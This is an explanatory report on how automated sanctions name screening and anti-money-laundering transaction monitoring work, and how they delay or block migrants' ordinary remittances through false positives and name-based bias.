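# Automated financial crime screening and migrants' access to remittance services

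## How does a remittance travel, and where is it screened?

A remittance is money that a migrant sends to family or community in another country, usually in small, regular amounts. *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (Global Issues, 2026), which covers new figures from the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), reports that a typical transfer is worth $300 to $400 and that a typical sender makes nine or ten a year. About 220 million migrants and members of diasporas support about 1.1 billion relatives this way. Roughly three quarters of the money goes on immediate needs such as food, shelter and utilities.

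Firms that carry remittances must also check them, using software that compares names with lists of sanctioned people and searches payments for signs of money laundering. Money laundering is the passing of criminal proceeds through transactions that look lawful. Anti-money laundering (AML) rules and checks are meant to keep those proceeds out of the financial system, and in this report the term also covers checks against terrorist financing. Most governments base their AML rules on standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that also lists countries with weak controls. When the software flags a lawful payment, the firm may delay or block it, and sometimes closes the sender's account.

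### Volume and price

The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gives its latest worldwide remittance total, $856 billion for 2024, of which $653 billion went to low- and middle-income countries. IFAD puts the flow to these countries in 2025 at $728.6 billion, but because the two figures come from different organizations, the difference between them is a poor guide to a year's growth. Totals also change after publication. In December 2024 the World Bank expected that year's flow to these countries to be $685 billion, $32 billion more than it now reports.

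Prices differ by remittance corridor, the route between one sending country and one receiving country, such as the United States to Somalia. The World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide*, a database of 367 corridors, put the global average at 6.36 percent in its September 2025 report, or $12.72 on the $200 that is standard for such comparisons. Newer prices are slow to appear. For example, Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), published in September 2026, still used prices from the third quarter of 2025 for sending money to India.

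According to the World Bank, digital services cost around 4 percent and cash services around 7, and sub-Saharan Africa is the most expensive region to send to. The World Bank also found that banks charged an average of 13.4 percent at the end of 2024, about three times the price of a transfer from a mobile money account. The cost includes a fee and a margin on the exchange rate, which senders often can't see. The UN's target is an average cost of 3 percent by 2030. In *Sending Money Home*, a brief for Sweden's aid agency, Theodossiadis, Hassanali and Norrlid (2026) expect the world to miss it, since the average cost fell until 2021 and then rose again.

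### One transfer of $200

Suppose a hotel cleaner in Chicago sends an ordinary remittance of $200 to her father in a small town in Ghana. She uses a money transfer operator, a non-bank company that sends remittances and needs bank accounts to settle them. Western Union and MoneyGram are the best-known operators. Banks, post offices and mobile phone companies also sell this service.

She gives the operator her own details and her father's name, phone number and town, and pays the $200 plus the fee. The operator sends an instruction to its paying agent in Ghana, perhaps a local bank or a shop. Her father shows an identity document and collects his cedis, often within minutes. (He could also have had the money in a bank account or a mobile wallet. Only 35 percent of the services that IFAD looked at in 2025 were digital from end to end, Global Issues reports, so cash at the far end is common.)

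At this point the cleaner's dollars may not have left the United States. The agent has paid from its own funds or from a balance the operator placed with it beforehand. Later the operator adds up its transfers to Ghana and asks its bank to send one large sum to the agent's bank. The two banks probably have no accounts with each other, so the payment goes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for banks abroad and so can carry payments between countries. If the operator loses its bank account, or the agent's bank loses its correspondent, the operator has to find another way to settle and may have to stop serving the corridor.

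Each firm on the route sees a different part of this:

| Firm | What it knows of the sender | What it knows of the recipient | What it knows of the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money transfer operator | Name, contact details, usually an identity document, past transfers | Name, phone number or account, town | What the sender states, if anyone asks |
| Operator's bank | Usually nothing; its customer is the operator | Usually nothing | Settlement of many transfers at once |
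| Correspondent bank | Usually nothing, when the payment is a bulk one | Usually nothing | As above |
| Paying agent | Name, sometimes a phone number | Name and identity document | Rarely anything |

In a transfer between bank accounts, by contrast, the $200 travels as a separate payment, and every bank on the way sees both names. FATF's standards require firms to send the names and account numbers of both parties with a cross-border payment (Sahu 2021, *Financial Integrity and Financial Inclusion*). For occasional payments under 1,000 dollars or euros, firms must still send these details but need not verify them.

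Some operators can shorten the chain by using the receiving country's domestic fast payment system, if it has one and they have access to it. They can then send the last leg straight to the recipient's account or wallet and avoid part of the correspondent route. The World Bank reports that the mere existence of such a system in either the sending or the receiving country lowers the price of a $200 transfer by 0.3 to 1 percentage point, mainly through competition.

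In the ordinary bulk arrangement, though, the banks the operator depends on know almost nothing about the cleaner. They can instead judge the operator by where it sends money, how much it sends, and how good its own checks appear to be.

### Sanctions law and AML law

Firms run these checks because of two bodies of law, which punish different failures. Sanctions forbid dealings with named people and organisations, and sometimes with most of a country. A prohibited payment of any size, even a $200 remittance, can bring a penalty. In the United States, the Treasury's sanctions office can fine a firm that had no idea it was paying a sanctioned person, and Britain has had a similar civil rule since 2022.

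AML duties follow FATF's risk-based approach, under which checks should be stronger where risk is higher and simpler where it is lower. Supervisors penalise banks for weak controls or for failing to report what they should have noticed, so a bank that unknowingly carries a launderer's payment has not necessarily broken AML law. FATF's standards let countries exempt some activities where they have shown the risk to be low. A second exemption covers financial activity on an occasional or very limited basis, but Sahu points out that it excludes money transfer. A small remittance can therefore qualify for simplified checks but will seldom be exempt altogether.

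The difference affects how firms set their software. A firm can be fined for missing a sanctioned person, but if it stops an innocent person with a similar name, it loses some staff time and perhaps a customer. AML law leaves more room for judgement, but Sahu argues that many firms don't use it, and that their risk-averse behaviour excludes poor customers whom the standards would allow them to serve.

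### Three automated checks

The first check happens when the cleaner registers. Software calculates a customer risk score from the details she declares, typically her nationality, address, occupation, type of identity document and the countries she expects to send money to. Firms ask low-scoring customers few questions, but they ask high-scoring customers for more documents and monitor them more closely afterwards, and some firms turn them away.

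In a 2017 survey that Sahu cites, 26 percent of people without bank accounts in low-income countries named the lack of official identity papers as the main barrier. Identity requirements vary widely by country. Malaysia accepts refugee cards and work permits, and the United States accepts the consular cards that Mexico issues to its citizens abroad. India lets people open a basic account with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint, but the account can't receive money from abroad, so migrants can't use it to send money to their parents. The World Bank notes that rigid rules limit undocumented migrants to cash, which is also the more expensive channel.

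The second check is name screening, in which software compares the names in an account or payment with lists of sanctioned people and organisations. The operator normally screens the cleaner and her father before it releases the transfer, and screens its stored customers again whenever a list changes. The paying agent may screen the father too. Correspondent banks screen the names they receive, so a payment from one bank account to another can pass through several screens, each with its own settings. All of them have to allow for differences in spelling, so they stop near matches as well as exact ones.

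Transaction monitoring, the third check, is software that looks for suspicious patterns in customers' payments. It applies rules or statistical models to amounts, timing, destinations and numbers of recipients. Because it needs a payment history, much of it runs after the money has gone and covers weeks or months of transfers. The operator monitors the cleaner's transfers, and the operator's bank monitors the operator's own account, which shows a stream of cash deposits and large payments abroad.

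A hit in name screening usually delays the current transfer. Monitoring more often produces a hit after the recipient has the money, which puts the next transfer or the account at risk.

### What happens to an alert

An alert is a warning from screening software that a person or an AI agent must clear or escalate. Suppose the software finds that the father's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The operator holds the $200 and an analyst opens the case. The quickest way to rule out a match is to compare dates of birth, but the sender may never have given her father's, so the analyst may have to ask her for it. If the details don't fit the listed person, the analyst clears the alert and the operator sends the money. An alert on a lawful customer or payment is a false positive.

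If doubt remains, the case goes to a more senior investigator, who may ask how the sender earned the money or how she is related to the recipient. If the match is real, American law requires the firm to freeze or reject the payment, depending on the sanctions, and report it to the Treasury. Even if the match is not confirmed, the firm can refuse the transfer and return the money.

An alert from transaction monitoring can also lead a financial firm to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities that records suspicion, not proof. In the United States, a money transfer operator must file one when suspicious payments total $2,000 or more, and the law forbids it to tell the customer. One transfer of $200 is far below that threshold, but ten that an investigator considers linked would reach it. After filing, the firm may keep the customer or close the account, and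 confidentiality limits what it can say about the reason.

Some firms now automate much of this work through agentic screening, in which AI agents gather evidence on an alert and recommend or make the decision.

De-risking means ending or restricting service to a whole class of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each. This is different from closing one customer's account after an investigation. A bank can de-risk an operator, or a foreign bank, without looking at a single sender. The World Bank's *De-risking in the Financial Sector* (2016) attributes the practice to both commercial considerations and concern about financial crime, which are strongest for clients that bring in little business and carry significant risk.

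### Hawala and pooled transfers

Many migrants send money by other means, such as hawala, a system of money transfer through brokers who settle debts among themselves, often without moving money through banks. The cleaner would hand $200 to a broker in Chicago, who would message a partner in Ghana, and the partner would pay her father from cash on hand. The Chicago broker would then owe the partner $200. Transfers in the other direction may cancel the debt, or the brokers may settle it later with traded goods or one larger bank payment.

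People choose hawala because it is quick and often cheap, brokers reach places without bank branches, and customers know and trust them. It may be the only choice for someone without papers. Because brokers keep few records, it also appeals to people with something to hide, including those who want to get around currency controls. In some countries, people have few alternatives because banks have withdrawn. AidData's *Leveraging remittances for economic recovery in Yemen* describes how sanctions and AML rules have led many international banks to cut ties with Yemeni institutions since the early 2010s. Sending $200 to Yemen still cost only 3.74 percent in mid-2024, compared with a world average of 6.62 percent, so a low price does not prove that formal services are easy to get.

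Whether hawala is legal depends on the country. In the United States, a broker may offer it after registering with the Treasury as a money transmitter and obtaining any licence the state requires. Operating without the registration or a required licence is a federal crime. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates registers hawala providers. India prohibits hawala because its foreign exchange law reserves such payments for authorised dealers.

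Migrants also pool their money through congregations, savings clubs and hometown associations. Each member gives a little, and one of them sends the total for a funeral, an operation or a school roof. Pooling saves on fees. If each transfer has a flat $4 fee, sending $200 at once costs $4 instead of the $40 that ten people would pay to send $20 each. It also lets people without an account take part. Collecting for a funeral is generally lawful in the United States, but somebody who regularly forwards other people's money as a business needs to register like any other money transmitter.

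### How well anyone knows the flows

Cash sent through unregistered brokers is mostly missing from the statistics, which is one reason figures for single corridors are much less reliable than the world totals. Many corridor figures are estimated rather than measured. For the 2021 estimates in its *Bilateral Remittance Matrix (new)*, the World Bank divided each country's recorded receipts among the countries where its migrants live, in proportion to the number of migrants in each and to average incomes at both ends. The Bank acknowledges that migrant counts are late and incomplete, that some countries mistake trade or tourism income for remittances, and that money can appear to come from the country where the correspondent bank has its headquarters. It also assumed that no remittances flow between India and Pakistan.

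The model's estimates can be far from what countries record. It estimates that $200 billion left the United States in 2021, while the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances* gives a recorded outflow of $103 billion for 2024. Worldwide flows did not halve between those years, so a global decline does not explain the gap. Large senders are sometimes missing from the data. *Migration and Migrants*, from the UN's migration agency, IOM, notes that the World Bank's 2022 figures lacked the United Arab Emirates, usually one of the ten largest senders. Regional totals agree more closely. For remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean in 2025, the Inter-American Development Bank (2026) reports $173.7 billion and IFAD reports $168.6 billion.

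*The Geography of Remittances* (Clemens, 2026), an updated matrix that the Center for Global Development published in October, concludes that information on remittances has worsened in recent years. This makes it harder to know what happens when banks stop serving a corridor. If recorded transfers fall afterwards, families may be receiving less, or the same money may be reaching them through a broker, and the official data don't show which.

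## Why does name screening stop people who are not on any list?

Name screening software measures how similar two written names are, but it can't determine whether they belong to the same person. Two different people's names are sometimes spelled more alike than two versions of the same name, so a firm that wants to catch variant spellings of a listed name will also stop some people who aren't on the list. How quickly the firm can clear them depends on what else it knows about them, and it often knows very little about the recipient of a remittance.

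### How software scores a pair of names

Suppose a man in Minneapolis sends $200 to his brother in Somalia, Abdi Hassan Ali. Somalis traditionally have no family name, so these are the brother's own name, his father's and his grandfather's. Suppose also that a sanctions list includes an Abdi Hussein Ali. (Both names are invented.)

The software first puts the names into a common form. It uses a single letter case, removes accents and punctuation, and may ignore particles such as "al" and "bin". It also converts names in other scripts into Latin letters, which is the source of many variants. Written Arabic leaves out many vowels, as OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* explains, so people writing an Arabic name in Latin letters have to add them, and they don't all add the same ones. OpenSanctions, which publishes an open database of sanctioned people, also notes that migrants often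 change their names. Mohammed Al-Fulan, for example, may appear in later records as Mo Alfolan or Mike Fuller.

The software then compares the names. One common measure, the Levenshtein or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other. HASSAN becomes HUSSEIN in three edits: A to U, A to E, and an added I. To get a similarity score, the software divides the number of edits by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1. The longer full name has 16 characters, including spaces, so the brother scores 1 − 3/16, or 0.81. MOHAMED and MUHAMMAD, two spellings of one name, also differ by three edits, but they score only 0.63 because the longer spelling has just eight letters.

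A second measure, Jaro-Winkler, rewards names that share letters in roughly the same places and gives a bonus for a shared beginning. In the form that Osterrieder (2026), in *Sanctions Screening & Transaction Network Analysis*, teaches to finance students, the calculation has two steps:

J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two names, m is the number of characters they share at nearly the same position, t is half the number of those characters that come in a different order, and p is the number of identical characters at the start, up to four. MOHAMED and MUHAMMAD share M, H, A, M and D in the same order, so J is ⅓ × (5/7 + 5/8 + 5/5), or 0.78. Only the first letter counts towards the bonus, which raises the score to 0.80. The brother's name and the listed one share 13 characters, so J is 0.84, and both start with ABDI, which raises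 the score to 0.91.

Some software adds a phonetic code, which groups names by sound. The oldest, Soundex, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. MOHAMED and MUHAMMAD both become M530, so Soundex matches them. But it also matches HASSAN with HUSSEIN, a different name, because both become H250. Soundex and its successor Metaphone were designed around English pronunciation. MoJ Analytical Services (2024), a team at Britain's Ministry of Justice, uses Metaphone as its example of how a data system might become biased against non-English names.

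### What each threshold catches

The firm chooses a threshold, and the software raises an alert on any pair that reaches it. With the scores above, the choice works out as follows:

| Threshold | Edit similarity: stops the brother? | Edit similarity: links MOHAMED and MUHAMMAD? | Jaro-Winkler: stops the brother? | Jaro-Winkler: links MOHAMED and MUHAMMAD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
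| 0.70 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 0.85 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.92 | No | No | No | No |

No threshold on either scale links the two spellings and lets the brother's money through.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a three-part name has more letters that can match. But extending the spelling variants to three parts makes little difference. MOHAMED ABDI ALI and MUHAMMAD ABDI ALI score 0.82 on both measures, while the brother scores 0.81 by edit similarity and 0.91 by Jaro-Winkler.

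Many tools also compare names word by word. Salv, a screening vendor, scores each word and averages the scores. If Jaro-Winkler alone is used to score the words, the brother's name averages 0.92 and the two spellings of Mohamed Abdi Ali average 0.93. The two spellings now correctly score higher than the brother's name, but the gap is too narrow to rely on.

Regulators let firms choose the minimum match score. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, offers a public search tool with a slider for this score. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* explains that a lower setting returns more names, but OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a score and tells users to rely on their own risk assessments. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for firms that want fewer false positives. Most customers of a trade-screening product set the minimum at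 80 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*.

*The influence of ethnic name characteristics on string similarities* (Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues, 2026) compared different versions of the same people's names in a large population database and found that different similarity measures gave the same pair very different scores. A firm that changes its software but keeps its threshold may therefore stop a different set of customers.

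### Why common names collide

Even exact matching stops innocent people, because people share names. For any one name, the expected number of chance matches is the number of customers who have the name times the number of list entries that have it.

If an operator has 200,000 customers and five list entries share a full name, the number of matches depends on how common that name is among the customers. If one customer in 1,000 has it, 200 customers match five entries each, producing 1,000 matches. If only one in 100,000 has it, there are ten matches. When the customer base and the list both double, the matches quadruple. Fuzzy matching adds more because it also counts names that are similar enough to meet its threshold.

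Who gets stopped therefore depends partly on which names are on the lists. The broadest public count is from February 2023. *The Mohammad Bias*, published by Castellum.AI, a company that sells watchlist data, found about 18,500 individuals on the Canadian, Swiss, EU, UN, British and American lists. Forms of Mohammad were the most common, at 4 percent of the names, and Ali made up just over 1.3 percent. Most of the names were Slavic, however, because of the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

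The lists also differed from one another. People named Mohammad made up 9 percent of individuals on the UN list and less than 2 percent of those on Canada's main list. The name appeared 255 times on the main American list, compared with 104 times for Alexander. Castellum.AI attributes the small number of Slavic names on the UN list to Russia's power to veto new UN sanctions.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) gives a newer but narrower count. It covers people on the British and EU lists, as downloaded on November 4, 2026, who have a recorded birth date and a name in Latin letters. There were 7,103 such entries but only 5,296 different people, because many are on both lists. Someone who shares a name with a person on both lists can match twice. The count does not show which names are common.

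For an operator, the overlap between listed names and its own customers' names matters more than the average across all lists. An operator that serves Somalia or Pakistan has many customers called Mohamed or Ali, and one that serves Ukraine or Moldova has many called Alexander. Either may get far more chance matches than a bank of the same size whose customers' names are rare on the lists.

Software can reduce the problem by giving common names less weight. Liu and Frasincar's *FairNM* illustrates this with two Korean names, Ho-young Lee and Hyun-Jun Lee. If both parts of the name count equally, the shared surname raises the score to 0.68. If Lee gets less weight because it is common, the score drops to 0.53, below every default setting mentioned above.

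### The missing date of birth

A date of birth settles most chance matches. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested this with invented customers, many of whom he had deliberately given the names of listed people. A fuzzy screen stopped 1,653 innocent customers. Comparing birth dates cleared 1,355 of them, or 82 percent. The other 298 were people to whom he had given a listed person's date of birth and a similar-looking surname, so no check of dates could have cleared them. (With so many namesakes in it, the test can't show how often a real bank's customers trigger alerts.)

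Date matching also needs to allow for small errors. Half of the listed people in the test had small mistakes in their dates, such as a swapped day and month. A rule that escalated only exact date matches let through 49 percent of the listed people whom the screen had found.

The recipient's date of birth is often missing from a remittance's details, as it was for the cleaner's father in Ghana. OpenSanctions says that a firm screening for sanctions may have only a name and possibly a country of residence.

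OFAC's *Weak Aliases* explains how to judge a hit. If only one of two or more names matches, such as a surname, the hit is not valid. Otherwise the firm should compare the full list entry, including birth date, place of birth, nationality and passport number, with what it knows about its customer or payment. If it is missing much of this information, it should get more first. An operator can ask the sender, but a correspondent bank has no contact with him, so it has to send its question back through the other firms on the route while the payment is held.

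A birth date does not help to rule out a false match when the match is a place name. Because some sanctions cover most of a country, software may also search the free text of a payment, where the sender can say what the money is for. The manual for an Oracle screening product has separate entries for countries, cities and ports in this text. A reference such as "rent, Damascus Road" could therefore stop a payment between two people with no connection to Syria. OpenSanctions gives "ISIS" as an example of a vague match that often raises alerts, and Isis is also a woman's name. Operators settle through bulk payments that carry no such notes, so at the banks these false matches mainly affect people who send money from account to account.

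### Does accuracy depend on where a name comes from?

Researchers have tested this mainly on voter registers and artificial data, because real screening records are not public. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) note that such data are usually proprietary, and believe the benchmark they released in *OpenSanctions Pairs* is the first public one for matching sanctions records.

*Identifying Bias in Name Matching Tasks* (Karakasidis and Pitoura, 2019), an early test, found that popular algorithms performed worse on names of Asian origin and attributed this to the length of the names, according to Liu and Frasincar. Liu and Frasincar's own collection of 260,150 names from Wikipedia fits that explanation. Names in most of the languages they covered are 13 to 18 characters long, but Chinese and Korean names are shorter, so each typing error takes away a larger share of their match score. Chinese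 and Korean surnames also vary much less, which makes chance matches more likely.

In Huyut's test, the fuzzy screen found every listed person whose name he had left unchanged. When he spelled names the Turkish way, it found 90.5 percent of the people with Cyrillic names but only 69 percent of those with Arabic names (Abd al-Rahman, for example, became Abdurrahman). Adding a language model that compares names by learned similarity raised the rate for Arabic names to 74 percent.

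Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured gaps between ethnic groups in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*. They introduced realistic errors into the names in 848,566 records from North Carolina's voter register, then tried to match each altered record to its original. A version of Jaro-Winkler that gives rare names more weight missed 15 percent of white voters, 24 percent of Black voters, 46 percent of Asian voters and 52 percent of Hispanic voters.

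Those figures depend on assuming that clerks record minority names wrongly far more often. When the researchers gave every group the same error rate, the gaps were fairly small, so careless recording may matter more than the formula. They also tried a method that compares the structure of first names. It cut the gap between Hispanic and white voters from 36 percentage points to 10, but raised the rate of false matches from 0.55 to 4.28 percent.

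All these tests mainly measure missed matches, which let listed people through sanctions screening. False matches harm innocent customers, and attempts to reduce misses can produce more of them. A firm that learns its software misses Arabic names can lower the match threshold, but it will then stop more people with Arabic names who are on no list.

In *Through the Fairness Lens*, Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) tested 13 matching methods and found unfair results when one group's names resemble each other more than another's do, and when one group is over-represented in the data. They give the example of airport no-fly lists, where both conditions could lead to more false alarms for a minority. Some groups are over-represented on sanctions lists, and names probably resemble each other more in communities that share a small stock of them. But the study's social datasets were partly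 synthetic, so the size of the effect at a real bank or operator remains unknown. Audits have separately examined whether banks treat customers differently by origin.

### Firms pay for missed matches

Firms have a good reason to accept false positives, because they can be fined when screening misses a real match. In 2025 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of Britain's Treasury, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 for processing payments for a sanctioned man whom its screening had missed. He had opened an account in February 2023 with a British passport. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the passport changed one letter and added another in his first name as it appeared on the sanctions list, changed one letter in his surname, and left out his middle name. Over the next two and a half weeks the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. The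 fine would have been £320,000 if the bank's parent company had not reported the breach itself.

OFAC has faulted companies that send money abroad for weak screening. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on American guidance, quotes OFAC's finding that MoneyGram kept processing transfers for sanctioned people in federal prisons, partly because of "fuzzy logic failures". In a case against the payment company Payoneer, OFAC treated "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor. A firm faces no comparable penalty for holding up a transfer between people who are not on any list, so a cautious compliance officer will set the threshold for a name match low.

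OFAC offers some relief by marking certain aliases, such as "Ahmed the Tall", as weak because they are so short or generic that they would cause many false hits. It doesn't expect firms to screen for these, and it generally won't fine a firm with a rigorous compliance programme if a weak alias was the only sign that a transaction involved a sanctioned person. This helps with nicknames, but not with ordinary full names such as Abdi Hussein Ali.

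Still, the Bank of Scotland case is a poor argument for low thresholds. OFSI criticised the bank for using software that did not recognise common letter changes in English spellings of Russian names, and for not adding known spellings to its list. The bank already had the passport's spelling on a commercial list of politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions), which it used for a different check. That check raised an alert, but a member of staff wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted the sanctions.

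Adding known spellings would have caught the man without stopping people whose names merely look like his. A dictionary of names can also record that Mohamed and Muhammad are the same name but Hassan and Hussein are different, which can't be determined by counting the letters that differ. OpenSanctions' recommended method now combines such dictionaries with fuzzy matching. The dictionaries work only for spellings that somebody has entered, so firms will still need some fuzzy matching for the rest.

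### How often are alerts wrong?

According to the best official figures (European Commission, 2022), payment firms rejected 9.4 percent of cross-border instant payments in euros because of sanctions screening, and 99.8 percent of these rejections were wrong. Out of 10,000 payments, firms rejected 940, and about two of those rejections were justified. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) names false hits as one of four reasons why Europeans made so little use of instant payments.

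The 9.4 percent figure does not apply directly to remittances. An instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds, so an analyst has no time to review an alert, and firms reject payments they might otherwise have held and released. A money transfer operator can take a few hours to review one. But these instant payments were within Europe, where firms may well have recorded names more consistently than they do on the route from Minneapolis to Somalia.

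Most name-screening alerts are false. EU lawmakers wrote in the Instant Payments Regulation that the "large majority" of flagged payments turn out not to involve anyone on a list, as JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* reports. Vendors commonly say that 90 percent or more of alerts are false, usually without citing a study. Osterrieder's slides give 97 percent with no source. Some vendors attribute a figure of up to 90 percent to McKinsey, but that figure is for transaction monitoring, a different check.

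The percentage of alerts that are false is a poor measure of how many lawful customers a system stops. If one customer in a million is on a list, and the software finds that person but also stops one lawful customer in 1,000, about 99.9 percent of its alerts will be false. If it instead stops one lawful customer in ten, the figure rises only to about 99.999 percent, although the software wrongly stops a hundred times as many people.

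Migrants would learn more from the share of lawful transfers that firms stop, broken down by corridor and by the origin of the names. Banks and operators could calculate this share from their own alert records, but they seldom publish those records.

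## Which features of family remittances look like money laundering to software?

Transaction monitoring software looks for patterns that officials and bank staff associate with crime, rather than comparing payments with a list. These patterns include frequent small payments, cash deposits and several people paying the same recipient. Migrants who support relatives abroad show many of the same patterns, for ordinary reasons that payment data don't record.

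### How rules and scores work

Most banks monitor payments with fixed rules that raise alerts on amounts, counts and patterns, according to *JevRisk* (2026), a paper on rating bank customers' risk. Analysts review the alerts by hand and find that most are false. FATF requires monitoring but doesn't prescribe a method, so systems vary widely between firms, as Östman, Callisen and colleagues note in *AMLgentex* (2025).

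A simple rule sets a limit on some quantity over a period. An operator might raise an alert when a customer sends more than $2,000 in 30 days, or when more than three customers pay the same person in a week. The operator could also combine several signs into a score, giving a transfer 30 points for a high-risk destination, 20 for cash and 25 for a recipient with more than three senders, and raise an alert for review at 60 points. (All these numbers are illustrative.) If four sisters each pay in cash to send their mother money, each transfer scores 45 if she lives in Portugal and 75 if she lives in Somalia, so only the transfers to Somalia raise alerts.

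In machine learning, the software works out the weights from past cases. Östman and colleagues, several of whom work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, describe how developers usually prepare the data. The developer chooses a period of time and turns each account into a row of numbers. Some numbers come from registration, and others summarise the payments, such as the total received, the total sent and how many different people the account exchanged money with. The developer also labels each past account as suspicious or not, and the model finds the combinations of numbers that best separate the two groups. Their method labels an account suspicious if it sent or received even one laundering payment, so an unwitting recipient gets the same label as a launderer.

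Some models need no labels, such as an isolation forest, which measures how unusual an account's activity is. *JevRisk* points out that this is different from measuring whether the activity fits the customer. At a bank where few people send money abroad, a monthly transfer to Somalia may stand out, even if it is what one would expect of a Somali nurse with elderly parents.

### Ordinary transfers and the red flags they match

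Supervisors publish lists of warning signs, or red flags, which firms can turn into rules. American bank examiners use FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, a list from the council that sets their common procedures. In Britain the tax authority supervises money transfer operators, and its list is HMRC's *Understanding risks and taking action for money service businesses*. Ordinary family transfers resemble several entries:

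| What families do | Red flag it resembles | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Send a similar small sum every payday | Small transfers that seem intended to stay under a reporting or identification limit | FFIEC |
| Support one parent between several children | Many customers paying one person, or many accounts feeding a few people abroad | HMRC, FFIEC |
| Collect money in a club or congregation, which one member sends | Many small sums coming in and leaving for another country almost at once | FFIEC |
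| Send wages that an employer paid in cash | Large amounts of cash, or activity that doesn't fit the stated occupation | HMRC, FFIEC |
| Send money to the country they come from | Transfers to a higher-risk country | HMRC, FFIEC |

In the United States, a bank must report cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 by one person in a day. Breaking up payments to avoid that report is called structuring. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), cash transactions of any size count as structuring if they are arranged to evade the report. FinCEN, the Treasury unit that collects suspicious activity reports, adds that a firm doesn't have to file one just because a sum is close to $10,000.

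A cleaner who sends $300 from each pay packet because that is what she can spare is not structuring, but the software has only the amounts and dates of her transfers. FinCEN's guidance lets firms keep using suitable automated monitoring. Her transfers are far below $10,000, so they are more likely to trigger rules with lower limits. One FFIEC red flag, for instance, is a customer who makes deposits of under $3,000 into several accounts, then combines the money and sends it abroad.

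HMRC tells operators to set up a system that links transfers by recipient, because several senders may be keeping each payment below the level at which the operator must carry out checks. The Commonwealth's *Money Laundering Typologies*, which draws on FATF reports from 1997 to 2003, calls this pattern a "collection account" and associates it with "ethnic groups from Africa or Asia". It acknowledges that immigrants use such accounts lawfully and that criminals have copied the practice. The same overlap occurs in simulated bank data, where Östman and colleagues note that an earlier simulator generates "fan-in", in which many accounts pay one, as both a normal and a laundering pattern.

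A family relationship would explain the pattern. HMRC's guidance describes most transfers as small, cash-based and family-related, and rates customers with no family link to the destination as higher risk. An operator that followed the guidance closely would worry less about the four sisters once it knew they were sending money to their mother. But a rule that checks for a shared surname would often miss family relationships among Somalis, who traditionally have no family name.

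Sharing a home or a phone can also look suspicious. HMRC warns that customers with the same address or telephone number may be hiding their identities. FATF's indicators of migrant smuggling include migrants making transactions from the same device, along with the use of hawala. New arrivals who share a flat and borrow a cousin's phone could match both HMRC's warning and FATF's device indicator.

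FFIEC doesn't mention savings clubs or funeral collections, so the match in the table is an inference from its wording. Suppose a woman collects $20 from each of ten friends and sends the $200 to a bereaved family abroad that evening. Money has come in from many people and gone out within hours, a pattern that may be new for her. Money mules, who pass criminal proceeds through their own accounts, typically move money just as quickly. If the collection goes through a charity, it may also resemble an entry on FFIEC's terrorist-financing list that describes personal and charity accounts used to funnel money to a few people abroad.

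The source of cash is hard to show because cash has no payment history. HMRC acknowledges in *Factors to consider when visiting a money service business* that these businesses often deal mainly in cash and its origin is not always clear. It suggests examining the notes when customers bring in large volumes of cash. Notes that look like "street cash" may come from crime, but clean notes may come from a business that is hiding income, so the condition of the notes doesn't rule out wrongdoing. A payslip might show that the money was earned legally, but many workers paid in cash don't have one.

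Senders can do least about the destination. FFIEC lists any international transfer to or from a higher-risk location as a red flag, so every transfer that a Somalia specialist handles may match. Within that firm, the destination can't help distinguish launderers from other customers, but it brings every customer closer to the limit, as the 30 points did for the sisters.

Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not remove this effect. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a money mule detection model that excludes gender and ethnicity but includes customers' country of domicile and where their transactions go. Its developers warn that such data can lead to discrimination by proxy and recommend regular reviews. A short account history can also count against newcomers. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives the example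 of international students and temporary residents, who may have new accounts and make lawful payments abroad.

These lists show what supervisors tell firms to look for, but not how often a family's transfers raise an alert. FFIEC also states that a red flag is not by itself evidence of crime and that firms should look more closely to decide whether the activity is suspicious. A firm can follow that advice by requiring several signs before it raises an alert. But remittances often have several at once, because a migrant on low wages may be paid in cash, share a home and send money to a high-risk country.

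### The American advisory of June 2026

One official red flag describes remittances directly. On June 5, 2026, in response to an executive order, FinCEN and three American bank supervisors issued a joint advisory, FIN-2026-A002, which lists 18 red flags for fraud involving people who are not authorised to work in the United States (FinCEN, 2026). The fifth describes a worker in agriculture, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing who "opens a bank account with an ITIN" and whose account has "little to no transactional activity besides remittances to foreign jurisdictions".

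The American tax agency gives individual taxpayer identification numbers (ITINs) to foreigners who need to deal with it but can't get a Social Security number. The hotel cleaner in Chicago would match the description if she opened an account with an ITIN and used it only to send money to her father in Ghana.

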